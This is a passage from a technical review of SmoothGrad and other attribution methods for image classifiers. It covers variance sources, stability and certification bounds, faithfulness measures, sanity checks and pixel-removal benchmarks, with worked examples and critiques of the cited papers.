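The starting weights may account for less of the variation between maps than the rest of training does, despite the paper's title. When Woerl and colleagues gave every ResNet-18 the same starting weights and varied only the rest of training, such as the order of the training images, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. If that one set of starting weights was typical, about 33 percent of a map's mean squared length was common to all the networks, 8 percent depended on the starting weights, and 59 percent came from the rest of training. This rough calculation from average ratios suggests that fixing the starting weights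 would not make maps reproducible.

Averaging maps over networks does increase the ratio, in proportion to the square root of the number of networks, so averaging over 50 networks increases it about sevenfold. Woerl and colleagues recommend this for scientists who use a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth.

### How the variances add

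The law of total variance puts sampling and training on one scale. Let θ stand for the outcome of a random training run, with mθ and vθ for the exact mean and variance of the random attribution in that network. An average over n noisy copies in one randomly trained network then has the variance

Var(mθ) + E[vθ]/n.

Suppose training is equally likely to produce either of the two ReLU units from the first section, which switch on at 0 and 0.05 and have exact means of 0.69 and 0.60.

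| Networks | Copies per network | Variance from training | Variance from sampling | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.0022 | 0.0045 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.026 |

The last two rows use 500 gradients each. Spreading the gradients over ten networks halves the standard deviation but requires training all ten.

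FusionGrad's published formula pairs every noisy network with the same set of noisy inputs, so ten networks and ten inputs give 100 gradients but only ten independent draws of input noise. If the weight noise hardly changed the ReLU unit's gradient, the standard error would be 0.146, the same as for ten noisy copies of the input. Drawing new input noise for each gradient would reduce it to 0.046.

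Which terms belong in an error bar depends on the question. A bank explaining a decision made by its deployed model needs only the sampling term, because the network is fixed. The scientist with the tissue samples needs the training term too. If the input noise represents a measuring instrument's error, the error bar should include all of E[vθ], not E[vθ]/n, because more computation doesn't make the instrument more precise.

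None of these terms covers the choice of σ, which is one of the assumptions that Sarpong and Commey ask studies to report. We can gauge its effect by treating σ as random too, for example uniform over the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The exact mean gradient of the fast feature in the two-sine model then has a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with a standard error of 0.20 from 50 copies at σ = 0.2.

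## What averaging guarantees about stability

Using more noisy copies of an image brings the estimate closer to the exact mean m, but m itself can still differ between two nearly identical images. Stein's identity implies that averaging over Gaussian noise limits how sharply m can change as the image changes.

### A bound from the noise alone

Suppose that the output of f always lies between 0 and 1, as a predicted probability does. Pick a direction u of length 1, and let Z = u·ε/σ be the noise along that direction, which is a standard Gaussian number. Stein's identity then gives the component of m along u:

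u·m(x) = E[f(x + ε) Z] / σ.

The function that makes this largest outputs 1 wherever Z is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The expectation is then the average of the positive part of Z, which is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Choosing u to point along m gives

|m(x)| ≤ 0.399/σ.

The rate at which m changes has a similar limit. The second derivative of the smoothed model along u is E[f(x + ε)(Z² − 1)]/σ². It is largest when f outputs 1 wherever |Z| exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere, which makes the expectation 0.484. By symmetry it can't be below −0.484. A matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so its strongest effect is along a single direction, and therefore

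|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ (0.484/σ²) |x − x′|.

The step function from earlier attains the first bound. With σ = 0.2 the bound is 1.99, which is the slope of the smoothed step at the jump. Both bounds are proportional to the width of the output range. The two-sine model ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, so m could change by up to 29 per unit of input at σ = 0.2, but it actually changes by at most 2.7.

Class scores and log probabilities have no fixed range, so the bound doesn't cover the maps that Smilkov and colleagues or Mehrpanah and colleagues compute.

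### How far the bound reaches

Neither vector is longer than 0.399/σ, so the two differ by at most 0.798/σ, however far apart the inputs are. The second bound is tighter only when the inputs differ by less than about 1.65σ, which is about 0.25 when σ = 0.15.

A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of 12.2, about 49 times the limit of 0.25. A change of length 0.25 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about a sixth of one brightness level.

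Even within that range, the bound does little to limit how much the picture changes, because it limits the absolute change in m and people usually view maps rescaled to a standard brightness. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, prove that for any f with outputs between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹(f_σ) changes by at most |x − x′|/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. So when the smoothed model outputs 0.99, the length of m is at most 0.027/σ, or 0.13 with σ = 0.2. The bound on changes in m then allows m to fall to zero after an input change of only 0.011.

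The bound also says nothing about this particular model. Its derivation used only the fact that outputs lie between 0 and 1, so it holds equally for a trained network, the same network with random weights, and a table of coin tosses. If a SmoothGrad map changes as little as the bound requires, that is a fact about Gaussian averaging and no evidence that the map describes what the network learned. (Tests that randomize a network's parameters look for such evidence directly.)

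### If the gradient is bounded instead

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the gradient of f has length at most some constant M. This assumption suits unbounded class scores better. They state that m then changes by at most M/(2σ) times the change in input.

That constant is too small. For f(x) = M|x|, the mean gradient is M(2Φ(x/σ) − 1), and its slope at zero is 0.798M/σ. This is the worst case, so it is the correct constant. Their proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance between the two noise distributions to |x − x′|/(2σ). A gradient can point either way, so the means can differ by 2M times that distance, and the proof probably omits this factor of 2. They are still right that the constant doesn't depend on the number of features. But the two means can never differ by more than 2M, so the bound is informative only when x and x′ are less than about 2.5σ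 apart.

Both bounds concern exact means. If each estimated map is within e of its mean, two estimated maps can differ by up to 2e more than their means do. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad reaches this accuracy with probability 1 − δ if the number of copies is proportional to (M/e)² ln(d/δ), where d is the number of features. Their requirement for C-LIME has an extra factor of d and grows at least as fast as 1/σ⁴ as σ shrinks. Neither result gives a usable number of samples, because the constants are unspecified.

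In the experiments, both methods were stable with far fewer copies than the theory predicts. Smaller σ also improved stability, although the theorem gives a worse constant for smaller σ. The theorem describes the exact mean for the worst possible function, while the experiments estimated the mean from a finite number of copies. Smaller σ reduces the sampling error in that estimate, which may well have been the main source of instability on the small networks tested.

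### Certifying the brightest pixels

A certificate is a guarantee computed for one input that holds for every change to that input of length at most ρ. Levine and colleagues certify the top-K overlap, the number of the K brightest pixels that remain among the K brightest after the change. This overlap is closer to what a viewer cares about than the length of a vector is.

The lemma above applies to each pixel. Suppose a pixel's averaged value is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, its value can fall by at most ρ/σ = 0.15, and any other pixel's value can rise by at most 0.15. So the first pixel is certain to stay ahead of every pixel whose averaged value is now below 0.706.

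These comparisons imply a minimum overlap. If K = 100 and the 80th brightest pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 120th, then at least 80 of the original top 100 pixels stay in the top 100. If fewer stayed, at least 21 new pixels would have entered, and at least one of them would have come from below rank 120, because only 20 pixels rank from 101 to 120. The 80 brightest pixels are all certain to stay ahead of that pixel, so they would also be in the new top 100, which is a contradiction.

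The averages are only estimates, so the certificate has to allow for an error in every pixel at once. With 50 copies, 150,528 values and 95 percent confidence, the allowance is 0.395. The averages for two pixels would then have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the allowance to 0.031.

Even then, the certificates were practically empty for SmoothGrad with absolute values, scaled so that each map's largest entry is 1. For the squared version, the largest certified overlap was 0.023 percent of K. A likely reason is that the few extreme pixels that darken a displayed map also leave the other values too close together to tell apart.

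Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the largest fraction τ of entries in each noisy gradient map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging, so a pixel's final value is the proportion of noisy copies in which it ranks in the top τ. This spreads the values out and gives nontrivial certificates on ImageNet.

Averaging also limits how far a single pixel can fall in the ranking. Suppose τ is 10 percent and a pixel ranks in the top 10 percent in at least half of the copies. With ρ = 0.03, σ = 0.2 and 8,192 copies, that pixel is guaranteed to stay in about the top 31 percent of the exact average at any permitted input.

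The permitted changes are tiny. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, a change of length 0.03 can alter at most 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each.

To test larger changes, Levine and colleagues attacked the maps directly on CIFAR-10. A slightly relaxed version of their method was much more stable than SmoothGrad but only about as stable as SmoothGrad-Squared, which has almost no certificate. So the lack of a certificate is weak evidence of instability. They also found that training a digit classifier to resist adversarial changes hardly stabilised its gradient maps. Under attack, the overlap was 58.5 percent, versus 57.3 percent with ordinary training.

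### Certifying each pixel

An overlap of 80 percent doesn't identify which pixels are shared. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately. They add noise with σ = 0.15 to 100 copies of the image, run any attribution method on each copy, and mark the top K percent of pixels. They certify a pixel as important if it is marked with probability above 0.75, certify it as unimportant if it is unmarked with probability above 0.75, and otherwise abstain.

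The guarantee has a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.10, the length of the shortest change that could lower a probability of 0.75 to one half. The stated confidence is 99.9 percent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this length can alter about 650 values by one brightness level each.

The argument shows that a pixel certified as important can't become certified as unimportant within this radius, but it can lose its certificate. For example, a pixel marked important with probability 0.76 could fall to 0.52, where the procedure would abstain. This is slightly weaker than what Anani and colleagues state, which is that a certified pixel keeps its class throughout the radius. The guarantee covers only the majority verdict over noisy copies, so the ordinary attribution map of the altered image can still change completely.

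Abstention depends partly on the number of copies. With 100 copies, a single pixel needs the same verdict in at least 89 of them to establish a probability above 0.75 at 99.9 percent confidence. If the permitted 0.1 percent error is shared equally among 50,176 pixels, each needs 96. When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95, the certified share fell to zero for every method. This was inevitable because, at a true rate of 0.95, even 100 identical verdicts would occur with a probability of 0.6 percent, which exceeds the permitted 0.1 percent.

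They compared 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. They applied each method at the input and at the network's final spatial layer, then enlarged the coarse map from that layer to the size of the image. To test localization, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell on the correct photograph. Chance would give 25 percent.

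| Method | At the input | At the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Highest share certified, good localization | High share certified, good localization |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Second-highest share certified, good localization | Good localization |
| Gradient and guided backpropagation | Almost every pixel abstains | Highest share certified on convolutional networks, chance localization |
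| Integrated Gradients and input times gradient | Almost every pixel abstains | More pixels certified, good localization |
| Occlusion | Fewer pixels certified than with RISE, good localization | More pixels certified, good localization |
| GradCAM and related methods | Poor on both measures | More pixels certified, good localization for small K |

LRP passes the output score back through the network using rules that preserve its total, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients on the way back. RISE maps are more stable to begin with because each one already averages over 6,000 random masks. Certifying one image with RISE takes 100 such maps, or 600,000 evaluations of the network.

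At the final layer, the gradient is a practical example of the constant explainer. Its maps have almost the same grid-like pattern for every input, so they are easy to certify but don't show which parts of an input matter.

The certified share also depends on K for reasons unrelated to the explainer's quality. Suppose an explainer ranked the pixels at random in every copy. With K = 50, each pixel would be marked half the time, and the method would abstain on every pixel. With K = 5, each pixel would be unmarked 95 percent of the time, so given enough copies the method would certify the whole image as unimportant. For small K, only the pixels certified as important are worth counting.

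### Keeping the prediction when features are added

Another kind of stability concerns the prediction rather than the map. Suppose an explanation selects a quarter of an image's patches, and the network still classifies the image as a goldfish when the rest are hidden. If revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl", the selection was a poor explanation. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) call an explanation incrementally stable with radius r if revealing any set of up to r more features leaves the predicted class unchanged.

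Their method replaces the model with its average output over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can change that average by at most λ, because the feature makes no difference in the masks that hide it anyway. In the worst case, the leading class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ. The guaranteed radius is therefore

r = (leading probability − second probability) / (2λ).

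If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10 and λ = 1/8, the radius r is 2.4, so adding any two patches doesn't change the predicted class. The gap between the two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed four of the 64 patches at λ = 1/8, or one at λ = 1/2.

The argument requires each feature to be kept with probability λ, but the features don't have to be kept independently. Xue and colleagues therefore use a cycle of 64 masks in which every patch is visible in exactly 64λ of them. Evaluating all 64 gives the exact average, so this guarantee has no sampling error.

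However, at λ = 1/8 the network receives only an eighth of the patches at a time, which lowers its accuracy. Xue and colleagues measured this on 2,000 ImageNet images and found a larger drop for a ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer. The bound is also conservative. On 250 images, a search for patches that would change the class often failed until it could reveal about half the image, whereas the certificate covers at most 6 percent. The true radius lies between the two, because a failed search doesn't prove that no such patches exist.

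### A rate instead of a guarantee

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the demand that every addition be harmless. Their *soft stability* reports the stability rate, which is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a random set of up to r features is revealed. Any model will do, without smoothing, and sampling estimates the rate directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within e of the true rate with probability 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

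N = ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

An error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 samples, whatever the number of features.

They also offer a test for hard stability, meaning that no addition changes the class. If all of 459 random additions preserve the prediction, one can be 99 percent confident that at most 1 percent of all additions would change it. This bound is useful, but it doesn't establish hard stability. With 16 of 64 patches selected and r = 4, there are 213,053 possible additions, so up to 2,130 could still change the class. Checking them all would take fewer evaluations than the pixel certificate for RISE needs, although at r = 10 there would be billions to check.

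The stability rate can be high even when revealing a single patch is enough to change the prediction. Suppose one of the 48 hidden patches changes the prediction whenever it is visible and the other 47 are harmless. The hard radius is then zero, but the stability rate at r = 4 is 92 percent, because most random additions leave that patch hidden. Whether 92 percent is reassuring depends on whether extra patches appear by chance or someone picks them.

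Jin and colleagues also prove that mild random masking improves a lower bound on the stability rate. If the bound was 0.60, masking with λ = 0.8 raises it to 0.68. But the theorem assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, and masking can shrink that distance. If the gap between two class scores is a weighted sum of the visible features, masking multiplies the gap by λ everywhere, so no prediction changes and the stability rate stays the same.

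### Checking every perturbation

Verification methods bound the output over a whole set of inputs without sampling. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that an image divided into 64 segments has more than 10¹⁹ possible masks, so any sample covers a negligible part of them. A failed adversarial attack also doesn't prove that no successful attack exists.

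The simplest verification method passes intervals through the network, which covers every input change up to a given size. For the ReLU unit at x = 0.1 and changes of up to 0.2, the input lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the output lies between 0 and 0.3.

The intervals can be too wide because they don't account for how units depend on each other. If a network subtracts two identical copies of this unit, the output is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −0.3 to 0.3. More elaborate methods account for some of these dependencies but require more computation.

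Fel and colleagues build an attribution, EVA, from bounds on each class's score under permitted changes to the input. They subtract the lowest possible score of the predicted class from the highest possible score of any other class. If the result is zero or negative, no permitted change can put another class ahead. They then repeat the calculation with one group of pixels held fixed. That group's importance is how much the result falls.

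Each of the two results is a guaranteed upper limit on how far another class could get ahead, but the difference between them doesn't limit how much the true worst case changed. If fixing the dog's head makes the intervals much tighter, the head gets a high score even if the true worst case barely changed. So the importance scores carry no guarantee, even though the calculation covers every permitted change.

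## Whether the average is faithful to the model

People who use SmoothGrad to explain a network f usually rely on an argument like this:

1. SmoothGrad is the gradient of the smoothed model f_σ.
2. f_σ behaves like f where it matters.
3. So SmoothGrad explains f.

Apart from sampling error, the opening statement is a theorem for models without jumps. The conclusion therefore depends on whether f_σ resembles f. The phrase "where it matters" means little until someone specifies the inputs and the measure.

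### Where the smoothed model differs

Adding a fast ripple, 0.5 sin(30 x1), to the two-sine model changes f a lot but hardly changes f_σ. Raising x1 from 0 to 0.052 raises the model's output by 0.55 with the ripple, compared with 0.05 without it. But averaging over noise with σ = 0.2 multiplies the ripple's height by e⁻¹⁸, or about 0.00000002, so the map at the origin is still (0.98, 0.27). A user who looks only at the map cannot tell which of the two models produced it.

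A limit on how fast the gradient changes would rule out such ripples. If ∇f changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input, the plain gradient and the mean gradient m differ by at most L times the average length of the noise, which is at most Lσ√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 0.15, this bound is about 58L, so it is useful only if L is very small. A ReLU network has no finite L, because its gradient jumps at every border between linear regions.

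Even if f_σ resembles f closely, the map can leave out most of what both functions do. Add c × x1 × x2 to the two-sine model instead of a ripple. Averaging over noise leaves a product unchanged, so f and f_σ gain exactly the same term. The product's mean gradient at the origin is (0, 0), so the map is (0.98, 0.27) for every c. The share of the output's variance that the best linear fit captures is very different, however:

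| c | Output variance, σ = 0.2 | Share captured by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.218 | 19% |
| 100 | 16.06 | 0.3% |

The plain gradient at the origin doesn't depend on c either, so smoothing doesn't cause this. Both methods give only one slope per feature, which cannot represent an interaction that vanishes at the input.

Estimating the share takes little extra computation, because it equals σ²|m|² divided by the variance of the output, and the network already computes the outputs in order to get the gradients. The squared length of the estimated map is a poor estimate of |m|², though, because sampling error adds the sum of all the vᵢ/n to it on average, and for an image this sum can easily exceed |m|². This bias can be removed by splitting the noisy copies into two halves, averaging each half separately and taking the dot product of the two maps. A low share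 is a clear warning that the slopes predict the network poorly on noisy images. Even a high share shows only that they predict it well on those images, and doesn't establish how the network behaves on photographs.

The resemblance holds by construction if the deployed predictor is the smoothed model. Some systems answer with an average over noisy copies of the input, to obtain the kind of guarantees that Zhang and Frank study. SmoothGrad is then the gradient of the deployed predictor, provided that both use the same noise and average the same output. If the system averages probabilities while SmoothGrad averages gradients of class scores, the explanation describes a different function from the one deployed. If the system takes a majority vote, each copy contributes a 0 or a 1, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. SmoothGrad would then give a blank map, as it did for the step function,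 and one would have to use Stein's identity instead.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues give the distance between a model and its stand-in a name and a definition. Many explanation methods, they argue, implicitly replace f with a smoother surrogate f̃ and explain that. The *explanation gap* is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the training inputs:

gap(f, f̃) = ∫ |∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)|² dx.

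For SmoothGrad, the surrogate is f_σ. In the two-sine model, the origin contributes (1 − 0.98)² + (2 − 0.27)² = 2.99 to the gap at σ = 0.2 and 0.62 at σ = 0.1. The plain gradient uses no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition.

For most methods nobody can write the surrogate down, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy for the gap. They convert a map's values to ranks, take the spatial Fourier transform of the ranks, and compute the average frequency, weighted by power. They call this the *expected frequency*. Unlike in the earlier sections, frequency here means fineness of detail across the image, so grainier maps have higher expected frequencies. The proxy is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the gradient map and that of the method's map.

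The fast components of f connect the gap to the proxy. Surrogates mostly remove these components, so the gap should consist mostly of them. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that in images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, they appear as fine grain in the gradient map. This argument relies on kernel theory, which approximates very wide networks, and they advise caution where that approximation is doubtful.

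The table gives the expected frequency of each map, averaged over 1,000 images, with the gap in brackets. All values are multiplied by 10,000. Two of the four networks are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, and the other two are standard networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, smoothed ReLU | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
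| Gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| GradCAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

The published value for GradCAM on the ResNet-50 is 1.133, but the gap of 0.130 implies 0.133. GradCAM has the largest gap on both pretrained networks, while SmoothGrad's is slightly larger on the small ReLU network. SmoothGrad's gap shrinks to zero as σ does, so a small gap may only mean that the noise was too weak to have an effect.

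A gap of zero does not mean that two maps highlight the same features. The maps (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same power spectrum, so the proxy between them is zero, although they rank the features in opposite orders. On a real image, a map that highlights the lower left corner has the same expected frequency as its mirror image, which highlights the lower right. Mehrpanah and colleagues list insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage of the measure. That may be an advantage for measuring graininess, but faithfulness depends mainly on where the highlights are.

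Guided backpropagation's zeros probably have a simpler cause. The method changes how gradients pass through ReLU units, and neither the smoothed network nor this transformer contains any. If the software left the other activation functions unchanged, it computed the plain gradient.

Even the exact gap measures faithfulness only if the gradient is the right answer. The two-sine model's gradient has a gap of zero at the origin, yet under noise with σ = 0.2 its infidelity is eight times SmoothGrad's, because it predicts the effect of larger steps badly. The exact gap also doesn't reflect constant offsets. A surrogate that always outputs 0.3 more than f has the same gradient everywhere but may well assign a different class.

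### Smoothing the network instead of the explanation

One could also get a clean map by training a smoother network and using its gradient without averaging. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. At β = 0.9 the rounding is considerable, since SoftPlus outputs 0.77 at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. The gradient map's expected frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202, below the 0.286 that SmoothGrad reached on the ReLU network, and the gap stayed at zero.

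This seems to me the most attractive idea in their paper, because the map describes the same model that makes the prediction. However, it reduces accuracy. To compare networks at similar performance, they stopped training on Imagenette once validation accuracy reached 60 percent, which is low for ten easily distinguished classes. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended with lower validation accuracy than the ReLU network.

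The effect also depends on the architecture. In vision transformers trained from scratch on Imagenette, the expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, a smooth activation function, although the theory predicts a lower value for GELU. Retraining also doesn't help explain a decision that a ReLU network has already made.

### Randomizing the network

The best-known early test checks only whether an explanation depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each layer. They compared each new map with the original by rank correlation and structural similarity. A map that stays the same after the weights are randomized can hardly be explaining the network. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM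 changed as they should, while those from guided backpropagation changed little when the upper layers were randomized. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

Passing the weight-randomization test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For the two-sine model, an explainer that swaps the entries of the mean gradient reports (0.27, 0.98). Its output changes as much as SmoothGrad's when the weights are randomized, but it is wrong about both features.

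Later work questioned whether even a failed sanity check shows that a map is unfaithful to the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the task confounds the results, because maps from quite different networks may coincide for good reason if the object is the only informative thing in the image. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomizing from the top largely preserves the scale of the activations in lower layers, so some similarity between the maps should be expected. It also shows that uninformative, noise-like maps do very well on this kind of test.

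Suppose a gradient map is the sum of three unrelated parts: image structure that is the same for any weights, with variance 1; a signal that depends on the weights, also with variance 1; and grain with variance 8. The maps from before and after the weights are randomized share only the image structure, so their correlation is 1/10. Averaging 50 copies with independent grain reduces the grain's variance to 0.16 and raises the correlation to 1/2.16, or 0.46. The averaged map contains exactly as much information about the weights as before, but it looks much less sensitive to them. Ranking methods by how far their similarity falls after randomization therefore favors those with grainier maps.

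### Removing pixels

Most other tests delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction degrades. But a photograph with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may degrade because the image is unusual rather than because the deleted pixels were important.

Hooker and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 with a benchmark called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with an uninformative value, trains a new network on the altered images, and records its accuracy. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were the only methods tested that clearly beat a random ranking.

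However, ROAR tests attributions on a retrained network, which may use different features from the network being explained. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1 and the original model uses only x1. The attribution (1, 0) describes that model perfectly. When x1 is removed, the new network learns to use x2 and loses no accuracy, so ROAR scores this attribution no better than one that picked an irrelevant feature. ROAR measures where the data contain information about the class, which can be quite different from what a network uses if it was trained on photographs with a lot of redundancy.

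Another objection, from Rong, Leemann and colleagues in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), is that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 4, deleting those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a 4, from which a retrained network can still recognize the digit. Accuracy stays high, so the benchmark penalizes the map for being precise. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, so it tests the original network and needs far less computation.

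*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses ROAD to compare gradient maps from three networks, one trained normally, one trained adversarially (on images altered to mislead the network), and one trained adversarially with an added block that blurs its internal feature maps. The scores below are averages over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly, and higher is better.

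| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

With Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient, blurring lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on ImageNette, compared with adversarial training alone. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that smoothing preserves faithfulness, which is a fair reading of these mixed results. Comparing scores across networks is also a problem because one network may lose accuracy faster than another regardless of which pixels are removed. Scoring a random pixel ranking on each network would show how much of a difference comes from the maps.

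### Why the squared version wins

Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their paper on spectral properties, report two scores that don't involve retraining. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and averages the predicted probability along the way, so lower is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, so higher is better. These are their results for a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images:

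| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients, without the factor x − s | 0.227 | 0.210 |
| The same with squared gradients | 0.401 | 0.186 |
| RISE | 0.412 | 0.298 |
| Occlusion | 0.384 | 0.331 |

Squaring SmoothGrad's gradients greatly improves the insertion score but leaves the deletion score practically unchanged. The deletion scores differ by 0.004, which is less than the reported spreads of about 0.01.

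Mehrpanah and colleagues take the results as support for squared gradients, but they also ranked pixels differently for the methods without squares, using the negative of the signed gradient. Suppose three pixels have mean gradients of −0.9, 0 and 0.9. The signed ranking inserts them in that order, so the irrelevant pixel comes before one of the two influential ones. Any ranking by size puts both influential pixels first. A comparison with the squared mean, which also discards the sign but squares after averaging, would separate the two effects. If the squared mean did as well as the mean square, the old result would be due to the ranking and have little to do with cancellation under the noise.

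They also say they meant the scores to check their theory about pixel values, not to rank methods by quality. That caution seems wise, because RISE has the best insertion score in the table but the second-worst deletion score. It could look good or bad depending on which score was reported.

### The noise inside the test

Every one of these tests alters inputs too, so each has a perturbation distribution of its own. For infidelity, the expected squared error of a linear prediction, the effect of that choice is exact. Suppose the test uses Gaussian noise with scale τ. An attribution φ then scores the lowest possible infidelity plus

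τ² |φ − m_τ|²,

where m_τ is the SmoothGrad mean at σ = τ. The test thus measures how far φ is from the test's own preferred answer. In the two-sine model at the origin, whichever explanation shares the test's noise scale wins (lower is better):

| Attribution | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.1 | Test noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0002 | 0.0088 | 0.137 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.106 |
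| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 | 0.053 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.0057 | 0.0115 | 0.017 |

SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 comes last in two of the three columns and first in the other. Each column correctly measures how well four linear predictions do for changes of a certain size, but a benchmark that published only one column would appear to settle which explanation is most faithful.

Pixel removal has no such formula, but the same thing seems to happen. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that evaluation, like explanation, has a frequency bias. Deleting patches instead of single pixels acts as another low-pass filter across the image, which discards detail that a different perturbation distribution could have removed from the map. ROAD fills deleted pixels from their neighbours, which probably has a similar effect. A single pixel deleted from a patch of sky gets back almost its old value,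 but the middle of a large deleted region does not. Deleting the pixels picked by a scattered map would then do less damage than deleting those picked by a compact one, even if both maps picked equally important pixels.

The best remedy is to choose the perturbation for its realism, as a change that could happen to the input, and to do so before looking at the scores. Another is to train a network to have a known effect, instead of relying on removal. Lei You recently did this with networks in which a colour's effect persisted, vanished or reversed, though these planted effects are simpler than most of what a network learns on its own.

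### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues study attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A complete method's attributions add up to the change from a baseline's output, and a linear method gives the sum of two models the sum of their attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any such method and a class of models rich enough to include ordinary neural networks, inferring the model's behaviour from the attribution can do no better than random guessing. Their examples include judging how the output responds to a change in a feature and detecting whether the model relies on a spurious feature. Sarpong and Commey cite them for a less specific result, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so disagreement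 between methods is unavoidable.

SmoothGrad is linear, because differentiation and averaging are both linear, but it isn't complete, as the product x1 × x2 showed earlier. SmoothGrad-Squared is neither linear nor complete. If it were linear, the attributions of f and −f would add up to the attribution of the zero function, which is zero, but the squares are positive and cannot cancel. So the theorem does not cover SmoothGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared.

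Two models can have the same averaged gradient but respond in opposite directions to a small change in input. At the origin with σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad gives about 1.55 for both f(x) = 2 sin(x) − 0.3 sin(10x) and g(x) = 1.554x. Raising x by 0.1 from there increases g by 0.155 but decreases f by 0.053. A user who sees only the number 1.55 must make the same prediction for both models, so if the two are equally likely, the user will be right about the direction of change half the time.

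Evaluating the model at 0 and at 0.1 answers the question for certain. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that, for a concretely stated task, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than a general-purpose attribution.

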